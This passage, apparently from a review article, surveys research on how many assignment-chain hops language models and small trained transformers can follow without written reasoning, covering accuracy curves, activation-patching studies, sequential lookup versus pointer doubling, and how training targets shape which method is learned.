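Independent errors at each hop do not explain these curves either. After correction for guessing, Gemma-3-27B follows 94% of three-hop chains, so it would follow about 88% of six-hop chains if errors were independent. The corrected figure at six hops is 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero with 200 programs per length.

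Across all thirteen models, the median reach is 2.2 hops. Reach grows slowly with model size within a family, from 1.4 hops in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.6 in the largest one tested. The two OLMo models have the same reach although one has twice as many layers as the other, so extra layers alone are not enough to extend it. A 32-layer model that followed just one hop per layer would reach 31 hops. Jin and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 292 billion parameters and 43 layers. It reached 4.0 hops, and scored 42% at six hops and 38% at eight.

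The scoring method can change the apparent shape of the curve. Qwen3-8B scored 57.5% at four hops, 44.5% at eight and 15.5% at sixteen on programs with two chains, when an answer counted as correct only if the right root beat every other token in the vocabulary. A model that guessed between the two roots would score 50% at any length, so although the decline looks gentle, the scores from eight hops on are no evidence that Qwen3-8B follows the chain.

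The layers can also compute more than the model's short reach suggests. Jin and colleagues trained a LoRA, a small add-on, at the input of a single layer of Qwen3-8B and left all the original weights unchanged. Adding these 65,537 parameters raised accuracy on two-chain programs of 24 hops from 15.5% to 99%. The original layers could evidently follow long chains in long prompts once the add-on had changed their input. An accuracy curve therefore shows how much serial computation a model does by default, and gives only a lower bound on how much it could do.

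Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, ran a similar lookup test on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt gives a table for each hop, such as the Nobel laureate in physics for every year, so the model only has to match strings. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 made no errors at two and three hops and scored above 75% at four. Kimi on Wikidata chains and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on code also drop below 80% at about four hops. The prompts and guess rates differ, so the agreement may be partly coincidence, but in all three tasks every step has a single continuation.

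One recent result seems to contradict these results. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of if-then rules over random symbols. Most scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps, and all five small instruction-tuned models still scored 100% at 128 steps. Some of the sixteen are reasoning models that may write out their steps, which would explain their scores. But the instruction-tuned models were supposed to answer directly, and one of the larger ones with a perfect score was a version of Gemma-3-27B, whose base version scores at chance on six lines of code.

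The difference is probably due to distractors. These prompts contained one linear chain and no distractors, so a model could give the right answer without tracing any links. The 128-step scores are therefore weak evidence about serial depth, although they show that the length of a list of rules doesn't by itself confuse the models.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A chain can also consist of facts that a model learned in training. Detkov and colleagues also asked their Wikidata questions with real names and no facts in the prompt. They used a chain only if the model could answer each of its links as a separate question. The three models got 37–64% of two-hop questions right, compared with 100% when the facts were in the prompt. On questions with four or more hops, they scored 12% or less.

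In a third condition, the prompt gave the facts under their real names, among sixteen real distractor chains. This produced the best scores on long chains, 36–71% at six hops, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. Models can't have achieved this gain just by answering some questions from the prompt and others from memory, because the best scores from each add up to only 35%. They may be combining the two within a chain, using a remembered link to save a lookup. They may also be using the names as clues, since a real name often suggests a country or a century and could rule out many of the 17 chain ends. Invented names remove both possibilities, so scores with them measure lookup better.

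The location of the facts matters because attention can access a fact in the prompt at every layer, while a fact in the weights seems to be stored mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To answer who is married to the singer of "Imagine", a model must first retrieve John Lennon and then retrieve Lennon's wife. If the layers that store the second fact come before those that store the first, the computation has already passed them by the time it retrieves Lennon.

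Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried to isolate this kind of composition by teaching models invented facts. They made 693 triplets of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer as an example of composition. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, each in 30 paraphrases.

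The models recalled the separate facts nearly perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on the 243 held-out questions stayed at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the right answer was no more probable than a random answer from the test set, so these models had not made even partial progress.

Balesni and colleagues then tested the explanation about layers by training Llama 3 8B to store first-hop facts in its early layers and second-hop facts in later ones, the order that a two-hop question needs. Accuracy stayed at chance, and an extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person at a middle layer didn't help. So a wrong storage order can't be the whole reason. They suggest instead that training on separate facts teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output,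 in a form that later layers can't use as the input to another lookup.

Putting both facts in the prompt, in random order among ten distractor triplets, made composition work without any training. So did putting them in the same training document, but there the model could have learned to link Russ with Showing directly, without going through Hay. The prompt version is therefore better evidence of a two-hop lookup.

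Models can sometimes combine facts stored in their weights, though. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for example that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on what the model already knew about Scala for the second. The model recalled the first fact more than 99% of the time and the second about 65% of the time. It scored about 20% on the two-hop questions, which is far above chance, but it would have scored about 64% if it had combined the facts without further loss.

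Accuracy on questions answered from memory also depends heavily on which facts the question uses. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country but only 5% of the time when it was a year, even though both kinds of question need the same number of hops. Greenblatt likewise found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% with a set of better-known facts.

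The newer models in Greenblatt's tests do better from memory. On questions built so that the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, helped by meaningless filler tokens after the question, got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since answered some four- and five-hop questions correctly (Subramani, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*). These scores depend on how well a model knows the facts, how usable its stored form of them is, and how many steps it can perform in a row, so chains given in the prompt are a better way to measure serial depth alone.

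### Why long-context tests measure something else

Variable chains are best known from benchmarks for long prompts, which measure a different ability. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task called variable tracking, which scatters a chain such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2 through filler text. The model has to list every variable equal to 12345, which in this example means X1, X2 and X3.

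That answer is a chain of thought. Once the model has written X1, the next forward pass only has to find the line that uses X1 and copy the name beside it, and likewise for X2. No pass needs more than one hop, however long the chain is. If the prompt holds a single chain, a model can even answer without following any hops, by listing every variable name in the filler.

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether models perform as well when the prompt grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, using settings that most models handle fairly well at 4,000. They varied the number of hops for one model, Yi-34B. More hops lowered its score, especially in longer prompts, but its mistakes included empty answers and variables from other chains, so it was failing to find the right lines in a long text. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, let models write even more during variable tracking by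 prompting them to reason step by step before answering.

Recent scores vary widely with the design of the attention mechanism. In *Virtual Head Attention* (2026), a model using that design scored 92.6% on variable tracking at 32,000 tokens and 83.0% at 128,000. A comparison model with grouped-query attention, a common design in which several heads share their keys and values, scored about 3% at both lengths. *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention* (2026) tested five models that attend only to selected blocks of the prompt. At 64,000 tokens they scored between 55% and 98%, and a faster version of the method lowered their scores by 26 points on average. The task was the same in each comparison, so these gaps are evidence about how well a model finds lines in a long text, but they don't measure how many hops it can do in one pass.

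HashHop, a test that the company Magic published in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), gives a model a shuffled list of pairs of strings, in which the second string of one pair is the first string of another. The strings are random, so they have no meaning for the model to exploit. In one version the model writes out every string along the chain, and in the harder version it must give the last one without writing the others. Comparing the two versions shows directly how writing out the steps affects accuracy.

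Magic trained its long-context model, LTM-2-mini, on such lists. With written steps, the number of hops made almost no difference to accuracy. From one hop to six, the model scored 100% on prompts of up to 32 million tokens, 95% at 50 million and 85–95% at 100 million. Without written steps, it did nearly as well on two hops, with 80% at 100 million tokens, but its accuracy fell from three hops on.

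## A small transformer that traces assignments hop by hop

Accuracy scores show how far along a chain a model gets, but not which layers do the lookups. To identify those layers, Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer only on assignment programs, studied it during training, and then traced the root value through its layers.

### The programs and the model

The seventeen-line program below contains a chain that Wu and colleagues traced in detail (z to q to b to 8), with other lines added here for illustration.

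```
f=4
n=f
b=8
r=n
q=b
t=r
w=5
z=q
k=n
c=q
h=k
m=w
e=r
y=3
u=m
d=c
#z:
```

The answer, 8, is three hops from z, and every assignment outside that chain is a distractor. Every character is a token, so each assignment takes four tokens, counting the line break.

The program generator puts a number on the right-hand side of a line 30% of the time and an earlier variable 70%. When it extends a chain, it picks each existing chain with probability proportional to the cube of its length, so it is 27 times as likely to extend a three-hop chain as a one-hop chain. It picks the queried variable in the same way. Wu and colleagues then rejected surplus programs until questions of one, two, three and four hops were equally common.

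They chose this weighting because models in their early experiments had learned shortcuts, such as giving the value at the end of the longest chain. With several long chains in each program, that rule no longer identifies the answer. But the weighting makes another shortcut possible, which is to give the number on line 1. The first line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. The second line usually extends that chain, and the longer the chain gets, the more likely the generator is to extend it again. The root value of a long chain is therefore often on line 1.

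The model has 12 layers with eight heads each, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and 37.8 million parameters. It learned by predicting each next character in 450,000 of these programs, and saw no ordinary text or real code. After fifteen passes through them, or about 105,400 training steps, it answered more than 99.9% of the test programs correctly. Six runs with different random seeds went through the same stages of learning. In another run, Wu and colleagues kept 10% of the variable-number combinations out of the training data and tested the model on them. It did about as well as before, so it does not depend on having memorised pairs such as b=8.

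### Three phases of training

During the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number. It scored about 12%, barely above the 10% it would get by guessing a digit.

Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for thousands of steps. During this plateau the model relied on two rules: give the number on line 1, or give the number on line 2 if that line has one. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. It also did better on long chains than short ones, because the root value of a one-hop question can be on any line. Four-hop questions would therefore have seemed easier than one-hop questions to anyone looking only at accuracy by chain length.

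In the third phase, accuracy rose from 56% to 99% and eventually passed 99.9%, with good results for every chain length and answer line. The rise probably began at step 14,000, where the paper's figures and the project's website, Variable Scope, mark the transition. The paper's text also ends the second phase at that step, although it gives step 34,000 as the start of the third. One pass through the training programs takes about 7,000 steps, so the model had trained on each program about twice when the rise began, or about five times if the later step is correct.

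The reason the plateau lasted so long is less clear. Zhao and Du (2026) propose an explanation in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. The training signal that would raise a token's attention score is proportional to the attention the token already gets. If a head scores some other token five points higher, the useful token gets less than 1% of the attention, so its signal is weak. Learning stalls until the head attends less to the wrong token. In their experiments, the competing tokens were punctuation marks in code, such as the equals sign, so this is only a possible explanation for a plateau during which the model relies on a first-line rule.

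### Following the number through the layers

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to trace the root value. They changed only that number, for example from b=8 to b=5, and copied one vector at a time from the changed run into the original run. A patch succeeded if the model's top answer changed from 8 to 5.

When the answer was not on line 1, the number usually moved along the chain from one right-hand side to the next. The table shows the positions in the example program that correspond to those tracked most closely, and the layers at which they were tracked.

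| Position in the example | Hops from this line's variable to the number | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in b=8 | 1 | 6 |
| b in q=b | 2 | 7 and 8 |
| q in z=q | 3 | 8 and 9 |
| z in the question | – | 10 |

They also patched the outputs of single attention heads to find which ones move the number. The first hop, counting from the number towards the question, depends mainly on head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) and partly on head 7.7. The second and third hops depend mainly on heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4. Finally, heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the number to the colon at the end of the program, where the model produces its answer.

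Head 8.3 contributes to both the second and third hops. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents values similarly at every hop. That seems right, because a head that finds a line by its variable name should work equally well anywhere in a chain. The head can't do both hops in sequence for the same chain, because that would take two layers, so it probably does the second hop in some programs and the third in others.

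The route also shows when the model resolves the assignments. The causal mask prevents anything computed on the first sixteen lines from depending on the question that follows. If the number is already on the line z=q when the model reads the question about z, the model must have resolved that line regardless of the question. It must treat the distractor lines the same way, so in effect it runs the program from top to bottom and then looks up one result.

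Wu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single vector, to recover the value of every variable from the vector at each line break. The best probe got 31% of the assigned variables right and recovered the complete list only 9% of the time. They suggest that the model saves computation by tracking only the relevant assignments, but the earlier lines contain no information about which assignments are relevant. More likely, each value stays on its own line, and no line break collects them all.

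### Separate places for numbers and names

If each right-hand side holds a value that later lines use, it also needs a label identifying the variable the value belongs to. Wu and colleagues looked for both in the vectors entering layer 6. They compressed these vectors to 256 components and trained one classifier to read the number on a line from them and another to read the name of the variable being assigned. A penalty pushed each classifier to use as few components as possible. The number classifier kept 10 and the name classifier kept 26.

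A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also swapped these components between programs and left the rest of each vector unchanged. Swapping the 10 number components changed the answer to the intended number 92% of the time. Swapping the 26 name components made the model look up the intended variable 87% of the time. The model therefore stores a value and its label in largely separate subspaces (sets of directions in the same vector) and uses both. The failed swaps suggest that some of the information lies outside the chosen components, more so for names than for numbers.

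These results apply to programs whose answer is not on line 1, because Wu and colleagues excluded the others when they chose the components.

### A single lookup in a two-layer model

Patching the root value shows when the number moves, but not how the model selects which number to fetch. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) worked out how a much smaller model does this for a single assignment by examining its weights. The model has two layers with one head each, a width of 128, and an MLP only in the second layer.

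A prompt in their task assigns numbers to some of twelve variables and ends with a sum, for instance f=17 followed by f+19. Sums are taken modulo 59, so the answers run from 0 to 58. Either operand can be a variable or a plain number. Each assigned variable gets its number directly, so no lookup depends on another.

The lookup works as follows:

- In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and copies the variable's name. The equals sign at the end of the sum meanwhile collects the two operands.
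- In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose copied names match the operands, and fetches them.
- The MLP then adds the two numbers.

This is the two-layer mechanism of the induction head, except that the model passes the number to the MLP instead of giving it as the answer. Exoo and colleagues showed from the weights that the second layer's matching score is highest when two names are the same. They also found that the vector entering the MLP is almost identical whether the prompt writes the operand as 17 or as f. When they ran the addition part of the model by itself on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, it got 99.94% of the sums right.

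That division of labour carried over to cases absent from training. Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1+3 was missing, c+3 with c=1 was missing too. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two operand positions. The trained model scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions.

The model learned to add plain numbers within the first 5,000 steps. The lookup appeared abruptly between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the equals sign began to attend to variables and name matching sharpened. Even then, the model failed when the variable b was in an operand position where it had never appeared during training. The model learned to handle those cases only between steps 14,500 and 16,000.

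Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run of a model built to be easy to read, so a larger network may match names differently. Still, name matching fits the labels that Wu and colleagues found on the right-hand sides. It also makes the late move of the number in their twelve-layer model more puzzling. Two layers are enough for a lookup, but their patches first show the number leaving its own line around layer 6. Changing the root value doesn't reveal what the earlier layers do with the variable names.

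### The first-line rule in the finished model

The model that scores above 99.9% still uses a shortcut from its second phase. In programs of two, three or four hops whose answer is on line 1, the first layer copies the number directly to the final colon, without passing it along the chain. In one-hop programs with the answer on line 1, the model uses both routes. It stops using its rule for line 2 in the third phase. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its chain-following mechanism on top of the line 1 rule and overrides that rule only when it would give the wrong answer.

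Tests on programs of other lengths support this. Training programs always had sixteen assignments, and Wu and colleagues tested lengths from 2 to 25. The model stayed accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, probably because the rule depends on distance from the final colon. In a sixteen-line program, the number on line 1 is always 64 tokens before that colon, and changing the program's length changes the distance.

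The failure means that the chain-following mechanism was not working as a backup. If it could return an answer from line 1, the model would have stayed accurate at any length without the shortcut. Training provided little signal for developing that ability, because programs that the shortcut already solves produce almost no error to learn from.

Such programs are also common. Rules about the top two lines could hardly have produced the 56% plateau unless about half of the answers were on those lines. The headline accuracy therefore combines programs in which the model follows the chain with many in which it doesn't. The model probably doesn't follow the chain in Variable Scope's example of the hardest case, because the root value is on line 1. The page labels this example as four hops, although its chain has five assignments.

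### Four hops, and thirteen

The evidence for hop-by-hop movement is also weakest on the longest chains. In four-hop programs whose answer is not on line 1, Wu and colleagues can no longer detect the signal after the second line of the chain. Their measurements during training show weaker effects on the third and fourth lines than on the first two. They attribute this to the difficulty of tracking longer chains, but a model that had trouble tracking them would get some of them wrong. Four-hop questions make up a quarter of the programs, and the model makes fewer than 0.1% errors overall, so it must get at least 99.6% of the four-hop questions right.

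The number must therefore reach the output by a route that the patches don't detect. The model may hold copies of it at several positions, so that replacing one vector leaves the others to supply the old answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about components that can substitute for each other like this. Replacing the vectors at several positions together would test for such copies.

Pointer doubling is another possible explanation, because it lets the number skip lines. Suppose the example program had one more assignment, x=z, and the question asked for x. With one hop at a time, the number would go from b=8 to q=b, then to z=q, then to x=z, and then to the question. With doubling, it could go directly from z=q to the question without passing through x=z. That would explain a missing signal on the fourth line of the chain but not on the third, so doubling alone does not account for the results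 either.

The number of layers can't show whether the model follows hops one at a time or by doubling, because it has twelve layers, and four hops take only five layers by the first method and four by the second. The model could even join some of the links between variables in its first five layers, before it starts moving the number. Patches that change only the root value would miss this, so a test would have to change a link, for example q=b to q=w, and measure at which layer the activations on later lines change.

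Longer chains should separate the two methods more clearly. Wu and colleagues tested the model, without further training, on programs of up to 13 hops, and its accuracy stayed high at every length as long as the answer was not near the top of the program. (Their text excludes only answers on line 1, while the figure caption also excludes line 2.) At one hop per layer, 13 hops would take 14 layers, two more than the model has. Layers 6 to 9, where the patches show the number moving between lines, would be enough for only about five hops. If the model really followed these chains, it must have covered several hops in some layers.

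But a 13-hop chain leaves little room for distractors. If these programs also had sixteen assignments, only three lines were outside the chain. When the answer is below line 2, lines 1 and 2 are two of those three, so at most two numbers appear below them, one of which is the answer. A model that ignored the top two lines and picked a number from the rest would be right at least half the time, and probably much more often because most lines do not introduce a number. The high scores on long chains are therefore weak evidence that the model follows them, let alone that it has learned doubling. A fairer test would lengthen the programs along with the chains, so that 13-hop chains have as many competing numbers as four-hop chains.

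Models trained in other ways seem to trace chains faster than one hop per layer. *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, a blog post inspired by the study, describes models of two to five layers that had to give the value at every variable instead of answering one question at the end. The length of chain they could resolve grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers.

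## One hop per layer or doubling: what training produces

Sequential lookup and pointer doubling both take three layers to follow a two-hop chain, so a model trained on such chains shows which method training produces when neither needs fewer layers. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* and found that it did one hop per layer. The models in *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer* learned a form of doubling instead. The two experiments differ in much more than chain length, and later work on training suggests which differences matter.

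Guo and colleagues' transformer has three layers with one head each. Its prompts hold five two-hop chains, written as pairs of tokens, and end with the first token of one chain. With two chains instead of five, a prompt might read:

```
p q r s q t s u p
```

The pairs p q and q t lead from p to t, so the answer is t. The other two pairs form a distractor chain. The chains interleave at random, but each chain's first pair always comes before its second. Each prompt assigns new roles to the 30 vocabulary tokens, so there are no facts to memorise. The training signal comes only from the final answer.

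### Guessing among the chain ends

For about the first 400 training steps, the model learns only to name the end of some chain. It gives all five ends about the same probability, so it is right about one time in five.

To do this, it has to distinguish ends, the last tokens in each chain, from bridges, the tokens in the middle. In the short prompt above, q, s, t and u all come second in a pair, but q and s also come first in a later pair. In the second layer, each token that comes second in a pair attends equally to all the first tokens so far and stores them. In the third layer, the final position attends equally to all the second tokens. Each second token raises its own score and lowers the scores of the first tokens it has stored. The scores of t and u are therefore only raised, while those of the bridges q and s are also lowered.

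Guo and colleagues measured this by applying the logit lens to what the third layer copies from the end tokens. At step 400, an end token raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of earlier bridges by 1.55. It had almost no effect on bridges later in the prompt, so the model was using the order of the tokens rather than a memorised list of bridges.

Around step 800, accuracy jumps to nearly 100%. In the finished model, the first layer gives q the note "p" and t the note "q". In the second layer, the final p attends to q, whose note is "p", and in the third it attends to t, whose note is "q". Following k hops this way would take k + 1 layers.

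With doubling, t would have fetched the note "p" from the earlier q in the second layer, and the final p would have found t directly in the third. The attention maps suggest sequential lookup instead, because at step 10,000 the final position attends to the matching bridge in the second layer, where it would have nothing to fetch under doubling. Guo and colleagues also skipped the MLPs at various stages of training and saw almost no change in accuracy, so the attention heads perform the lookup. They did not report patching individual links to confirm the mechanism.

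Traces of the guessing mechanism also seem to remain after training. At step 2,000, well after the jump, the end tokens lowered the scores of earlier bridges by 4.80, about three times as much as during the guessing phase. Wu and colleagues' model likewise kept its first-line rule after learning to follow chains.

### A three-parameter model of the jump

Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether sequential lookup causes the jump or merely appears at the same time. They reduced the transformer to three numbers, one for the strength of each step: α for copying the notes, β for the first lookup and γ for the second. With the dot products worked out, the model is

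S(u, M) = e^u / (e^u + M)

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N)

loss = −log S(ξw₃, V)

The function S gives the share of attention that goes to one item with score u when M other items score zero. N is the prompt length (23), V is the vocabulary size (30), and ξ is a constant that Guo and colleagues set to 30. The weight w₁ is the strength of the notes, w₂ is how much of the bridge reaches the final position, and w₃ is how much of the right end reaches it.

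Each lookup depends on the steps before it. If all three parameters start at zero, w₁ is about 1/24 and w₂ about 1/47, so the second lookup gets less than a thousandth of its full signal. Increasing one parameter does little until the others have grown too. When Guo and colleagues trained the reduced model by gradient descent, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, and then all three parameters rose together and the loss fell sharply.

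The reduced model cannot guess among chain ends, and it lacks the transformer's slow early improvement. Guo and colleagues conclude that guessing produces the early improvement and sequential lookup produces the jump. The first conclusion is convincing. For the second, the simulation shows that three steps that depend on one another are enough to produce a sudden jump, but not that they have to be the steps in sequential lookup.

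Doubling leads to the same equations. With doubling, t finds the earlier q through its own note, which has strength w₁, so that lookup has score βw₁. It then copies the note stored at q, which arrives with strength w₁w₂, so the final lookup has score γw₁w₂. A doubling model would therefore have the same flat start and jump, so we can't use the simulation to explain why training produced one method rather than the other.

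It is also unclear when the first layer starts copying notes. The paper's main text says it starts during the guessing phase, but an appendix describes that layer's attention as uniform at step 400. The appendix fits the reduced model better, since in that model the notes strengthen together with the two lookups. Guessing is also possible without the notes, because first and second tokens always alternate and position alone tells them apart.

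### Pretrained models and distractors

Guo and colleagues then tested Llama2-7B, a language model trained on general text, with two-hop stories. They used six templates about family, places, languages, biology and time zones, and invented names for the places and species so that the model could not rely on facts from its training. In one template, A is B's mother, B is C's mother, and the model has to name A's grandchild.

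Llama2-7B usually gave the right answer when the prompt contained one chain. Adding a distractor chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half in every template, and made the end of the distractor chain nearly as likely. As the number of chains grew, the model kept dividing its probability almost evenly among their ends.

Guo and colleagues fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the model for 1,000 steps, with four prompts per step, on 1,000 prompts that each had one distractor chain. Afterwards, the model gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt. They had predicted this, because a model that looks up names should not be affected by the number of distractors.

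The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned model follows the chain, but doubling would generalise to extra distractors just as well. An even split between chain ends also doesn't show that Llama2-7B guesses in the same way as the small transformer, because any method of picking out chain ends would give the same split, and Guo and colleagues did not trace Llama2-7B's attention heads.

Newer models did somewhat better. With one distractor, Llama3.1-8B, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. With more distractors, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the right answer, while OLMo-7B gave it a lower probability. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the jump that the small transformer showed, but this remains a guess because they did not fine-tune any of the three.

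Sentence order may explain part of the failure. Llama-3.1-8B did well on Jin and colleagues' two-hop code, which can be run from top to bottom. In Guo and colleagues' stories, the sentence about A and B comes before the one about what B leads to, so the model can't resolve the first sentence as it reads it. The prompts in Muşat's *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) contained four interleaved chains of equations and also put the root values first. The language models tested there were almost perfect on chains of up to five hops, even though the prompt asked for only the number.

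### Doubling in models of two to five layers

Each prompt in *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth* contains four chains, with root values 0 to 3, and 150 assignments. An assignment such as c>u gives u the value of c. Each assignment extends a randomly chosen chain, so the chains average about 37 assignments. The model has to answer at every variable, 300 times per prompt.

The models have two to five layers with one or two heads each. Training each model took about eight days on an Nvidia 2080 GPU. The table's hop columns cover the two-head models and come from curves of accuracy against chain length. A variable assigned a number directly counts as zero hops.

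| Layers | Accuracy, one head | Accuracy, two heads | Accuracy starts to fall | Accuracy reaches chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 34.7% | after 2 hops | 8 hops |
| 3 | 30.9% | 42.3% | after 4 hops | 13 hops |
| 4 | 55.4% | 66.7% | around 10 hops | 29 hops |
| 5 | 72.0% | 97.7% | low 20s | – |

Random guessing would score 25%. The five-layer model loses little accuracy on the longest chains. Nearly two fifths of the variables are more than 22 hops deep, so even if all the model's errors were on those variables, it would still get about 94% of them right. At one hop per layer, five layers would cover only four hops, so the model must be combining hops in parallel.

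The attention maps suggest how the model does this. In the first layer, a variable on the left of an assignment attends to the earlier mention of the same name. In the second, it attends to the variable or number that the earlier mention got its value from. In later layers, it attends to positions that have already resolved part of their own chains, so it advances several hops at once. Replacing the activations of either first-layer head with those from a different prompt cut accuracy to about 24%, which is chance. Replacing single heads in later layers showed that at least one in every layer also mattered a great deal. These tests used a single prompt, and although they show that the heads are necessary, they don't show that each layer doubles the number of hops. The accuracy on long chains is stronger evidence for parallel lookup.

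The models also shortcut back-to-back reassignments such as c>u;u>s;s>n, where each assignment directly continues the one before. In the second layer, all the variables in this run attend directly to the c at its start, skipping the hops in between.

This trick explains only part of how many hops the models can follow. By the post's rule, n layers should cover 2^{n−2} hops, or eight hops for five layers. Since each assignment picks one of four chains at random, about a quarter of the hops join neighbouring assignments. Skipping those would raise the average by a third, to about 11 hops, which is half of what the five-layer model manages. If the model searches by name as well as by position, five layers can cover 15 hops, or 20 with the trick. The same estimate gives about 1, 4 and 9 hops for two, three and four layers, close to where their accuracy starts to fall. However, the five-layer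 model also answered every variable correctly in a prompt with a chain 43 hops long, so it probably has other ways of saving steps.

Each model trained for eight days, but in that time the two-layer, two-head model went through its million prompts 889 times and the five-layer one only 279 times. The one-head models learned more slowly, and the five-layer one was still improving at the end. The three-layer, one-head model got much worse late in training, which is probably why it scored below the two-layer one. The exact growth rate is therefore uncertain, but undertraining can't have created the advantage of depth, because the shallow models made more passes over their data.

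### Why the two experiments disagree

Guo and colleagues' model did not need to use fewer layers, but the models in the doubling experiment could follow most of their chains only by combining hops.

The training targets differ as well. In the doubling experiment, the model is trained to output every variable's root value at that variable's position. It can then read this value at later positions instead of tracing the chain again, so the training targets are also the partial results that doubling uses. In Guo and colleagues' task, the model is trained to output an answer only at the final position. Recording at t that p leads to it does not help unless the model has also learned to search for that record from the final position.

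The order of the pairs probably matters too. In the doubling experiment, a variable's value is always available earlier in the prompt. In Guo and colleagues' prompts, the rest of the chain comes later, so the model can double only by collecting names at the chain ends.

The amount of training also differed hugely. Guo and colleagues' model saw about 5 million answers, while the five-layer doubling model saw about 84 billion. Sanford and colleagues' doubling models likewise had to answer at every position, and they trained on a mixture of chain lengths. None of these experiments changes one factor at a time, so they can't show which factor determines the method a model learns.

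### Targets along the chain

Muşat isolated the effect of intermediate targets on whether a model learns at all. Each prompt contained four interleaved chains, with random vectors in place of letters. One version of the task trained the model to output only the final vector of each chain, while the other trained it to output every vector along the chain.

All 64 training runs that used only final targets failed on three-hop chains, in models with one to eight layers. Depth can't explain this, since four layers are enough for three hops even at one hop per layer. When trained with targets for the whole chain, models with enough layers learned chains of up to five hops. Guo and colleagues' model learned two hops from final answers alone with a similar amount of training. But random vectors may be harder to match than letters, so the limit for ordinary tokens could be higher than two.

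The models learned the nearest links first. In a 24-layer model with one head per layer, trained on four-hop chains, little changed for the first 450 passes through the data. Then an induction head formed across layers 14 and 21 and retrieved the first item of the chain. A head in layer 22 soon reused it to retrieve the second item, and heads in layers 23 and 24 followed for the third and fourth. Muşat attributes this to the targets along the chain, each of which requires the model to learn only one new head rather than the whole mechanism at once.

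That model ended up with five useful layers for four hops, as sequential lookup would predict, even though its prompts allowed doubling. Three 12-layer models trained on three hops used four heads each, although three would have been enough. Their circuits differed considerably. Muşat confirmed this by replacing the attention patterns with idealised ones and checking that the error stayed low. So intermediate targets alone don't lead to doubling. Muşat placed them all at the query position, where a model can satisfy them by collecting one item after another. In the doubling experiment, the targets are spread along the chain.

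### From short chains to long ones

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved that the mixture of chain lengths can decide whether a model learns to double. Their task alternates between lookups in the prompt and lookups in memory:

f(x) = (σ_k ∘ π_k ∘ … ∘ σ_1 ∘ π_1)(x)

The prompt gives each σ_i, which is a permutation of N items. Each π_i is a hidden permutation that stays the same in every prompt, so the model has to learn it from examples. A transformer can solve the task in log₂ k + 1 layers by doubling.

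If training uses only full-length chains, a learner needs either exponentially many examples in k or exponentially many computation steps. The proof covers learners that work from averages over the data, a standard stand-in for gradient descent. Learning is hard because a model that has most of the hidden permutations wrong is right hardly more often than chance, and correcting one more permutation barely improves its accuracy. In principle, about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify all the permutations.

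Including shorter chains in training removes this obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained on one hop, then two, then four, doubling each time, and proved that the number of examples needed then grows only polynomially in k and N. At each stage, one layer learns to join two links that the layer below has learned. Training on all these lengths together also works. A layer gets no useful signal until the one below it has learned its part, so the layers still learn in order.

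The proof relies on a setup that makes training much easier. The model has a separate output for each chain length, connected to the layer that should compute it, and the matrices that decide what each head copies are fixed in advance. The model only has to learn where to attend and how to read out the result. The proof therefore shows that gradient descent can find the doubling solution in a model designed for it, but not that it would find doubling rather than another solution in an ordinary transformer.

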